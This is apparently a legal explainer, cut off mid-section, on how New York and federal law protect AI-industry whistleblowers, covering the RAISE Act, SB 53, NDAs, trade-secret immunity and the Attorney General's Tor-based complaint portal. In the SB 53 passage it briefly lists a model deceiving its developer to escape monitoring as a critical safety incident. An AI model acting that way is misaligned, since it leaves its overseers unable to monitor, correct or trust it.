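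The judges found that James's retaliation claims rested partly on the workers' protests against unsafe conditions, which the federal act clearly protects. They added that the claims would fail even if the act only arguably protected the protests, because the NLRB was already considering essentially the same allegations and the court and the agency might have reached inconsistent results. James's separate claim about safety measures was moot because the state had withdrawn its COVID-19 guidance.

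James asked for permission to appeal, and 14 other states and the District of Columbia supported her. Gottlieb and Raoul (2022), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, argued that she had sued over the two men's individual complaints, not their joint action. They warned that the court's reasoning could block a state's case even when two workers made parallel complaints to a state agency. The warning is fair, since the court objected to claims based only "in part" on protests. But the argument was harder to make because Smalls and Palmer had approached managers with about a dozen colleagues, and Amazon's stated reasons for firing Smalls included his conduct at the protest.

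The ruling still stands. In October 2022, James agreed not to seek further review and Amazon dropped its own suit, so New York's highest court never decided the question (Dastin, 2022, *Amazon, NY attorney general call off COVID-19 litigation*). *Garmon* also remains in force. In late 2025, a federal judge relied on it to halt a New York law that would have given a state board some of the NLRB's work (Proskauer, *Halted Federal Judge Stops Enforcement of New York's NLRB Trigger Bill*). He noted that some Supreme Court justices had shown interest in reconsidering its scope.

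For AI workers, the effect probably depends on whether they act together and what they complain about. Data labelers who jointly protest that reviewing violent material is harming them would be in a similar position to the Amazon workers. An engineer who reports on her own that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be in a different position, because she is acting alone and her complaint concerns the public. A joint letter from engineers about the same model is harder to classify, and an employer would probably cite *People v Amazon.com* against them.

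Preemption can also defeat a worker's own lawsuit, because it depends on the subject of the dispute, not on who sues. Workers who acted as a group may therefore want to file a charge with the NLRB as well. They have only six months to do so, so someone who plans around Section 740's two-year deadline could miss the federal one.

The First Department did not rule out using Section 63(12) against retaliation, so James could try again on behalf of an AI worker who had acted alone. She would have to show repeated or persistent illegality, and a single dismissal might not be enough. A worker who waited for her to sue could also miss the deadline for a private claim. Her case against Amazon ended more than two and a half years after the company fired Smalls, which is past even today's longer deadline.

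## Do the RAISE Act and other laws protect AI whistleblowers?

The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. The original bill barred large AI developers from retaliating against employees who reported grave risks, but lawmakers deleted that section before passing it in June 2025. Employees who report a violation of the Act have to rely on Section 740, or on laws against defrauding governments and investors if the facts fit. Some of those fraud laws also offer rewards, but a complaint through the Attorney General's portal is not enough to qualify for one.

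### The section that lawmakers deleted

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 27 March 2025. Section 1422 of that version prohibited large developers from preventing employees' disclosures to the company or the Attorney General, or retaliating against employees for making them. The protection applied if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm".

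Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted with little human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The employee was protected even if the company was breaking no law.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a judge for a temporary or preliminary order against it. The Attorney General could also sue for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, to be paid to that employee. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) pointed out that the bill provided these protections without using the word "whistleblower".

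The deleted section would have given some workers more than Section 740 does:

- **Direct reports:** an employee could have gone straight to the Attorney General without telling a supervisor first.
- **Outside testers:** the section also bound a developer's contractors and covered unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. A testing firm could not have fired an engineer for reporting the developer that hired it. Most data labelers would still have had no protection, because their employers do not assess or manage that risk.
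- **Enforcement by the state:** the Attorney General could have sued over a single act of retaliation. Under Section 63(12), she has to show repeated or persistent illegality.
- **Less specific dangers:** the risk had to be unreasonable or substantial, but the section did not require it to be "specific". An employee with a well-supported but general fear of losing control of advanced AI might have qualified.

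In other ways it was weaker than Section 740. It applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced models, and it did not provide for back pay. An employee who reported only that a developer had not published its safety plan would not have been protected, because a missing document is not in itself a risk of critical harm. But the section preserved workers' rights under other laws, so an employee could have used both.

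### When it disappeared, and why

In June 2025, both houses passed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), 6953-B. Section 1422 of that version covers penalties for developers. Its only reference to employees lets a company redact published documents to protect their privacy. Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it.

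The March 2026 amendments replaced the whole text. The resulting version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section either. Its "Loss of equity" section only stops a fall in the value of shares from counting as property damage under the Act, and does not protect employees' shares.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the deletion to the 2026 amendments. But the section was already missing from the June 2025 text, so Hochul's negotiations with lawmakers did not cause the deletion. They were a chance to restore the section, though. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she wanted to adopt California's AI law, which protects whistleblowers. The final Act copies much of the California law, including its definition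 of catastrophic risk, but leaves out its worker protections.

The only stated reason comes from Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. He said the New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

Section 740 provides most, but not all, of the protection that the deleted section offered. An employee of a large developer who reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can usually rely on Section 740, which also offers better remedies. But the law does not match the deleted section on direct reports, outside testers or enforcement by the state.

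### What the final Act does for workers

Section 1424 of the Act, a savings clause, provides that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Without it, a developer sued by a worker under Section 740 might argue that the legislature had written a complete set of rules for frontier AI and that older, more general laws no longer applied. The clause makes that argument very hard to win.

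The savings clause creates no new rights. Another section bars private lawsuits over violations of the Act, so an engineer fired for reporting a violation cannot sue under the RAISE Act. She can still sue under Section 740, because that claim is over her firing rather than the violation she reported.

The Act will help workers indirectly by making more conduct illegal. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework. If the developer promises in that framework to test whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and managers skip the test, an engineer can report a violation of the law, not only a danger. This does not help if the promise appears only in an internal policy outside the framework.

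Workers will also be able to report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. It must set up a way for members of the public to do so, but the Act requires it to review only developers' reports. Section 740's usual conditions apply to an employee who reports to DIGIT this way.

### Other laws that may protect a report

The table compares four laws that cover some AI workers. None of them is a general substitute for the deleted section.

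| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York False Claims Act | Current and former employees, contractors and agents | Fraud involving state or local government money, including some tax fraud | No fixed list, but the report must be part of an effort to stop the fraud or bring a case | 15% to 30% of the money recovered, for a person who files a lawsuit |
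| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, and violations of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | None |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | Individuals who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible violations of federal securities law | The SEC, in writing | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |
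| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate | None |

Only the New York False Claims Act can readily cover a report made to James alone. A worker who wants protection under one of the other laws must also report to a recipient listed in that law, and should do so before the employer can retaliate.

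#### Fraud involving public money

Under the New York False Claims Act, a company that knowingly cheats the state or a local government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Act matters to AI workers because public agencies buy AI products, and a vendor may lie about safety to win a contract. The Act does not apply if the company lied only to private customers, because no public money is involved.

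A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. Suppose a developer sells a tutoring chatbot to a city's schools for $4 million after falsely certifying that it passed a required safety test. If a judge treats the whole price as the loss, the company would owe three times that, or $12 million, before penalties. The employee who brought the case would receive $1.8 million to $3 million if the government took over, and $3 million to $3.6 million otherwise.

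To earn that share, the employee has to file a lawsuit; a tip through the portal is not enough. The lawsuit stays sealed while the Attorney General investigates. If James sued the company based on a tip, the employee might lose the chance to bring a case. Anyone who knows of fraud against a public agency therefore has good reason to talk to a lawyer before using the portal.

The Act protects employees from retaliation even if they don't win a reward. It covers lawful steps toward a case and "other efforts to stop" a violation, and employees have no general duty to warn a supervisor first. An employee who wins can recover twice the lost pay, with interest. The engineer in the earlier example lost $225,000 in salary before her case ended, so she could recover $450,000 plus interest.

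#### Lies to investors

If a publicly traded developer told shareholders that it had fixed a security flaw when it had not, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would protect an employee who reported this to a manager or a federal agency. A report to James's office alone would not qualify, because her office is a state agency. The employee would have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the US Department of Labor, about a quarter of the time that Section 740 allows.

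*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers employees of a public company's contractors, as the US Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). An engineer at a private testing firm might therefore have a claim after reporting fraud by a publicly traded client. The report would have to concern a lie to investors or another violation listed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so reporting only that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

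The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers. It covers private companies that raise money from investors as well as publicly traded ones, because both must obey the laws against securities fraud. If an employee's information led the SEC to collect $20 million from a developer that had lied about its safety tests, the reward would be between $2 million and $6 million.

Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), so an employee fired after telling only her manager or James cannot use it. She can still qualify for an SEC reward if she reports to James first and sends the commission the same information within 120 days, because the SEC will treat her as having reported on the earlier date. But she may lose the reward if she waits for James's investigators to question her, since the SEC generally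 pays only for information that a person volunteers before an official request.

#### California's rules for frontier developers

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the closest existing law to the section New York deleted. It bans frontier developers from retaliating against employees, but protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists among these incidents deaths from stolen model weights and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The ban therefore covers a safety tester but not a salesperson who hears about the same failed test.

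For SB 53 to protect an employee's report of a danger, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, for example by failing to publish its safety framework, even if the violation poses no danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the catastrophic risk threshold as too high but does not mention this second protection.

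SB 53 also includes measures aimed at making retaliation less likely. California Labor Code provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack require developers to tell covered employees about their rights, and require large developers to let them report concerns internally and anonymously. New York has no equivalent requirement for anonymous reporting. One would be useful because employees could give the company a chance to fix a problem without revealing their identity. For employees to benefit fully, Section 740 would need to count such a report as notice to a supervisor.

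### Bills that could change the law

In Congress, the main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" from AI
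- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Under the bill, workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. Employers could not use an arbitration clause to keep a case out of court.

The bill would leave a gap for New York workers because it covers violations of federal law but not state law. To be protected, an employee who reported that a developer was breaking the RAISE Act would also have to show a danger. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to add state AI laws and to name state attorneys general as recipients of reports. They also want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could argue that any response, however superficial, left the worker without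 protection.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* recorded no further action by 5 June 2026. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. Workers can check whether the final defense bill, which Congress often finishes in December, includes the amendment.

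Other members of Congress have drafted their own protections. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a set. According to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), three House members introduced a bill in October to protect whistleblowers at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC has jurisdiction over most AI companies.

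Two New York bills would rewrite Section 740 for all industries, but they would affect AI workers very differently. Each was still in its chamber's labor committee in January 2026. If the bills do not pass by the end of December, they will lapse with the two-year session and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (S7453, 2025) would protect employees who report dangers as well as violations, including those they reasonably believe "will occur". An employee who learned in December that a developer planned to ignore the RAISE Act in January would have a much better claim than under the current law. The bill would also allow damages for emotional distress, and the employee would have to prove only that the report was a motivating factor in the retaliation.

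S7453 keeps the duty to tell a supervisor first. The first item in its list of exceptions reads only "illegal or dangerous business", which looks like a drafting error. The matching list for public employees begins with an exception for employers that have not posted the required notice of workers' rights, so the sponsors may have meant to write the same exception here.

The New York State Assembly's bill A7743, *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), would remove the duty to tell a supervisor and would protect employees who disclose violations to the public, presumably including journalists. But it would remove danger as a ground for protection, so an engineer who reported a hazardous but lawful model would have no claim. Violations would include breaches of internal rules that an employer adopts under a statute, and those rules would probably include a safety framework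 written to comply with the RAISE Act.

A7743 also has a drafting problem, because it changes "public body" to "the public" in the list of those an employee may report to. Employees who gave evidence in a government investigation would still be protected, but the bill no longer clearly covers a confidential, unprompted complaint to the Attorney General. Lawmakers would need to fix this before the bill could help the people James addressed in September.

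### Does New York need an AI whistleblower clause?

In most states, the best argument for a special law to protect AI whistleblowers is that dangerous AI development is often legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet against the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the break-in at Hugging Face as an example, since an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government might have had no protection. But they name New York as the exception among the states because Section 740 covers dangers as well as violations, so Bores's reason for deleting the RAISE Act's whistleblower section would have been weaker in almost any other state.

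Section 740, as a general law, can also cover many reports that an AI clause would miss. One example is a report about a chatbot that encourages a few teenagers to hurt themselves, which does not meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk and would not have met the higher one in New York's deleted section. Another is a report about a start-up that builds products on another company's model, which would fall outside both laws.

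Some changes campaigners want for AI workers would be just as useful in other industries. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, and ask Congress to make lost equity recoverable. New York could do the same by adding the word "equity" to Section 740. An employer's motive is also hard to prove in any industry. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the two were unrelated. The easier test of motive in S7453 would help workers in such disputes, whatever their industry.

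The case for an AI clause is much stronger for outside testers. Researchers at independent evaluation groups often examine a developer's models under a partnership, not as its employees or paid contractors. They may be the first to notice that the developer has published only the favorable results. If their own organization fired them for speaking up, Section 740 might not help them, for the same reason it might not help a labeler at an outsourcing firm.

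Congress made a similar mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it. New York could protect outside testers now by restoring the part of the deleted section that covered them, alongside Section 740.

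Restoring the Attorney General's power to sue over retaliation would also help. An investigation could uncover internal messages like those James obtained from Amazon, though a $10,000 penalty would not deter a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

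## Can a confidentiality agreement stop a worker from reporting?

A confidentiality agreement probably cannot stop an AI worker from telling the Attorney General about a suspected violation of law. This is less certain for a danger that breaks no law. New York has no general statute that cancels such agreements, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. In either case, describing a problem is much safer than copying the company's files.

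An employer that cannot lawfully fire a worker for a report may still threaten to sue over it. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise to keep the company's information secret. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, even using public information. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as its training methods. It can apply to an employee who signed neither agreement. *De Facto Gag Clauses* (2014), an article by whistleblower lawyers, warns that fear of such a lawsuit discourages employees from reporting, whether or not the employer would win.

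### Promises of silence under New York law

Courts refuse to enforce some contracts because enforcing them would harm the public. In a Cornell Law Review article, Garfield gives two established examples: contracts to conceal a crime and contracts to suppress a witness's testimony. In *Chambers v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1995), a federal judge in Manhattan refused to let promises of silence keep former employees from discussing possible age discrimination with the opposing side's lawyers.

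A worker who answers a subpoena from James is therefore in the strongest position, and one who reports a crime such as hacking is nearly as safe. There is less legal authority on workers who complain, without being asked, about a civil violation such as poor data security, and even less on those who report a danger that breaks no law.

Section 740 should help in all these cases if it protects the report, though the two arguments for this are inferences from the statute. First, a judge would be reluctant to enforce a promise not to do something the legislature has specifically protected. Second, the section forbids employers to "penalize" current and former employees for protected reports, so suing one over such a report might itself be retaliation.

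Lawmakers have gone further on particular subjects. One New York law voids settlement terms that stop a person from taking part in a government investigation, but it covers only certain settlements of discrimination claims. Another bars public authorities, but not private companies, from signing confidentiality agreements that hide their own illegal conduct. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts to block the reports it protects. The section deleted from New York's RAISE Act would have done much the same.

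### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, risked losing equity that had already vested. Some had only a week to decide, Gizmodo reported.

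Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left that spring. The equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Refusing left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

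Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that his signature was on some of the documents that allowed the company to take equity back.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). More than 500 people may have signed, though AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements in June.

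That month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization
- let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
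- not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

The letter's signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers. This understated their legal right to report illegal conduct to a government office. But an agreement can silence people even if it is unenforceable, particularly if they would have to risk most of their savings to find out. Much of what the signatories asked for was also freedom to speak to the public, which Section 740 does not protect.

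If a company canceled a former employee's vested equity because she had complained to James, she would have a strong argument that this was retaliation under Section 740. Her argument would be weaker if the company canceled the equity because she refused to sign an exit agreement, since she would not yet have reported anything.

In the closest New York case, D.E. Shaw, an investment firm, withheld part of departing employees' earned wages until they gave up their legal claims against it. Daniel Michalow challenged an arbitration award that enforced this practice, and the First Department ruled against him in 2024. In *Motion for Leave to File as an Amicus Curiae*, Leung (2025) argued on behalf of three worker and whistleblower groups that the judges had examined the contract less closely because it contained an arbitration clause. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court,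 declined to hear the case in *Matter of Daniel Michalow v D.E. Shaw & Co., L.P* (2025).

That refusal was not a ruling that the practice is lawful, and giving up legal claims is different from promising silence. But an AI worker with an arbitration clause might find it just as hard to persuade a judge to examine an exit agreement closely.

### Can a company block a report to the SEC?

Federal law is much clearer about reports to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, Code of Federal Regulations) forbids anyone to stop a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact breaks the rule.

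The SEC has used the rule often. In 2023 it settled with five companies over their employment agreements or practices, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert QA SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from voluntarily contacting the SEC. A federal court in New York has held that the rule protects investors as well as employees, The National Law Review reported.

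In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally restricted its workers, according to ABC News. Senator Grassley then wrote to the company and asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint.

SEC Rule 21F-17 does not cover reports to James, so a developer would not violate it by threatening to sue an engineer for telling the attorney general's office about a dangerous model. If the engineer also knew that the company had lied to investors, she could report that separately to the SEC, and the company could not lawfully use an NDA to stop her.

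### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets to the government in some circumstances without being liable under federal or state trade-secret law. The U.S. Code sets out this immunity in *Economic espionage* and *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A report to James's office has to meet all four requirements in the table.

| Requirement | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
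|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is in confidence | A private complaint | A post on social media |
| It goes to a government official or an attorney | A report to James's office or the worker's own lawyer | A leak to a journalist |
| Its sole purpose is to report or investigate | Sending only what explains the complaint | Using the same information to bargain for severance pay |
| It concerns a suspected violation of law | A suspicion that the company lied to customers about a safety test | A fear about a hazardous but lawful model |

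The worker can disclose the secret to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, such as through a lawyer. The worker does not have to prove the violation. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can also use the secret in court, as long as they file any document containing it under seal.

Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee or contractor about confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. This applies to agreements made or updated since May 2016. An employer that does neither can still sue the worker, but cannot recover legal fees or exemplary damages, which can be up to twice the ordinary damages. If a company proved a $100,000 loss from a willful and malicious disclosure, its maximum award would fall from $300,000 plus fees to $100,000. Whistleblower Network News'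 *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that the whistleblowers' lawyers argued OpenAI's agreements might also violate this Act.

The immunity covers claims under "trade secret law" and does not mention contracts, so a company could still sue a worker for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The worker would then have to defend themselves with the New York law arguments described above.

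### When the danger is lawful

Unlike Section 740, the federal immunity does not cover reports of danger. If the engineer described earlier tells James's office about the secret training method that lets her model give usable help with growing a pathogen, Section 740 may protect her job, even though the model's release breaks no law. But she has no immunity if the company sues her under trade-secret law.

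A worker who reports a safety concern to the state is unlikely to be convicted of theft of trade secrets. That crime requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and a safety report isn't made for that purpose. A civil claim doesn't require that intent, but the company would struggle to show that a confidential report to a state office had cost it money. The greater risk to the worker is probably the expense of defending a lawsuit.

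She can reduce that risk by leaving out technical details that the office does not need. The important facts are what the model did, who knew and what managers decided, and she can usually explain these without revealing how the company trained the model. But test results can themselves be trade secrets, so she should get legal advice before including them.

The immunity may cover the secrets needed to explain her report if she also suspects a violation. This could be a lie to customers about the hazard or, from January 2027, a large frontier developer's breach of its published safety framework. If she is unsure whether her suspicion is right, she can disclose the information in confidence to a lawyer to investigate the suspected violation.

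### Copying company files

The right to report a problem does not include a general right to take documents. The federal immunity does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so an engineer who broke into a restricted folder could be liable even if she sent the contents only to James. Section 740 does not mention documents.

Judges have considered how much material a worker took, why, and what the worker did with it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee said he had given company documents to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim because it was not yet clear what he had taken or whether he had used the documents only for that purpose. The judge also ordered him to return them.

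Mary Cafasso, who worked for a defense contractor, copied about 11 gigabytes of files before bringing a fraud case on the government's behalf. In 2011, a federal appeals court in California upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The judges did not decide whether public policy could ever excuse such copying, but said it could not excuse copying that was so extensive and indiscriminate.

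Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a California bank, had more success in court. He said he had copied documents connected with the wrongdoing he reported, and in 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him from some of the bank's claims. None of these decisions binds a New York state judge, but they suggest that a worker should be able to justify taking each document.

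New York's False Claims Act is more generous, allowing employees to obtain documents and send them to the state even if this breaks a contract, provided that their "sole purpose" is to stop fraud covered by the Act. The provision, which LegalFix reproduces, does not prevent a criminal prosecution. An employee whose company lied to a city's schools about a chatbot's safety test could rely on it to send James the real result. The engineer worried about pathogens could not, because her report does not involve public money.

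OpenAI's rules have become less clear about sharing documents with agencies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) did not prohibit staff from giving "documents or other information" to federal, state or local agencies. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff are always free to report to an outside authority, including a state agency, without telling the company first. But it no longer mentions giving agencies documents, and it lists taking documents outside the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". An employee relying on the policy would have to know which laws protect taking documents.

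Source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are especially risky to copy. In *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), New York's highest court upheld the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied trading code to an outside server before joining another company. He was not a whistleblower, but an AI worker who copied model weights could be suspected of a similar crime. Recording a document's title, date and location is safer, and James's investigators can then demand the document by subpoena.

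### Lawyers and classified information

Lawyers who work for AI companies have stricter duties of confidentiality than other employees. In 2013, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a fraud case against Quest Diagnostics because a company's former general counsel had revealed more of its confidential information than New York's ethics rules allowed. Those rules let a lawyer disclose what is reasonably necessary to prevent a client from committing a crime, or to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Rule 21F-17 also makes an exception for agreements covering certain information related to the legal representation of a client. A memo from the company's lawyers may be privileged, so other employees may want legal advice before sending one to James.

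Some AI developers also work for military and intelligence agencies. Giving classified information to someone not authorized to receive it can be a federal crime, and neither Section 740 nor the trade-secret immunity changes that. A worker with such information should not put it in a complaint to James, and should ask a lawyer about authorized recipients, such as the responsible agency's inspector general. A company's "confidential" stamp does not make a document classified, because only the government can classify information.

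## How does the complaint portal work, and how well does it hide a worker's identity?

The portal lets a worker send James's office a complaint, with files, without revealing a name or network address. It cannot remove identifying details from the complaint itself, and it does not protect a worker whose employer monitors the computer. From 1 January 2027, workers will also be able to report some serious AI incidents to DIGIT, but the RAISE Act does not guarantee them anonymity or require DIGIT to read their reports.

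### How to send a complaint

James's office opened the portal on 2 October 2019. Its press release, quoted in Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019), said no other US government agency let whistleblowers send documents and exchange messages electronically "without their identity being traceable". Maimin and McGee's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (2019) says the office particularly wanted complaints about industries it called "opaque". The office cited its 2018 report on cryptocurrency markets and its investigations of undisclosed data breaches. AI development is similarly opaque because outsiders rarely see a company's test results or internal warnings.

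The most detailed instructions come from law firms writing that month, including Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* and Cadwalader's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* (2019). They describe these steps:

1. Download and install Tor Browser, a free web browser that hides the user's network address.
2. Go to the whistleblower page on the Attorney General's website, which gives a specific address for submissions, and open that address in Tor Browser.
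3. Fill in a form describing the misconduct.
4. Upload any files that support the complaint.
5. Save the unique code that the portal provides. The worker uses it to exchange messages with the office about the complaint.

The portal's basic design seems to be the same as in 2019. Peters Brovner's *Can You Stay Anonymous as a Whistleblower?*, an undated law firm guide, describes the portal in the present tense as Tor-based, and James's office said in September 2026 that workers could still complain without identifying themselves. The form and address may have changed, though, so a worker should follow the office's website wherever it differs from these steps.

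An anonymous worker should keep the code somewhere safe and away from work. The office has no phone number or email address for her, so she has to return to the portal to see whether investigators have asked her anything. If the company later fires her and she sues, the code and the messages could also help her prove that she made the complaint.

### How Tor hides the sender

Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that is normally visible to websites and that an internet provider can match to a customer. Tor Browser hides this address by sending data through three volunteer-run computers in different places. The browser encrypts the data in three layers, and each computer removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the data next.

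The first computer has the sender's IP address but not the final destination, and the last has the destination but not the sender's address. James's office therefore cannot learn the worker's IP address from the connection, and neither could a company that obtained the office's records.

Some sites have an "onion" address that works only in Tor Browser. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, uses one for its tip system and warns that typing it into an ordinary browser such as Chrome will fail and leave a digital record. For the same reason, a worker using James's portal should open even the introductory page in Tor Browser.

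Tor does not hide that someone is using it. In December 2013, a Harvard student used Tor to email hoax bomb threats to the university. Harvard's records showed that he had connected to Tor over the campus wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. An AI company could search its own network records in the same way after receiving a subpoena, and at many offices it would find few Tor users.

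### Anonymous or confidential?

A report is anonymous if James's office does not know who sent it, and confidential if the office knows the sender's name but does not tell others. The office cannot leak an anonymous worker's name or be forced to disclose it, because it does not have the name. A worker who reports confidentially has to trust the office to keep her name secret, and a judge might still order the office to disclose it.

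However, investigators will find it harder to judge whether an anonymous worker was in a position to know what she describes, and they cannot call her as a witness. A worker who is unsure can begin anonymously and give her name once the office has shown interest, but she cannot become anonymous after giving her name.

She could also report through a lawyer, who can file without naming the client to the agency, as Peters Brovner points out. This is the only way to report anonymously to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. Even then, a whistleblower who wants a reward must eventually identify themselves to the agency, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*. James's portal does not require a lawyer, but an engineer who wants to report the same false safety claim to both James and the SEC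 may find it simplest to have one lawyer send both reports.

### What can still identify a worker

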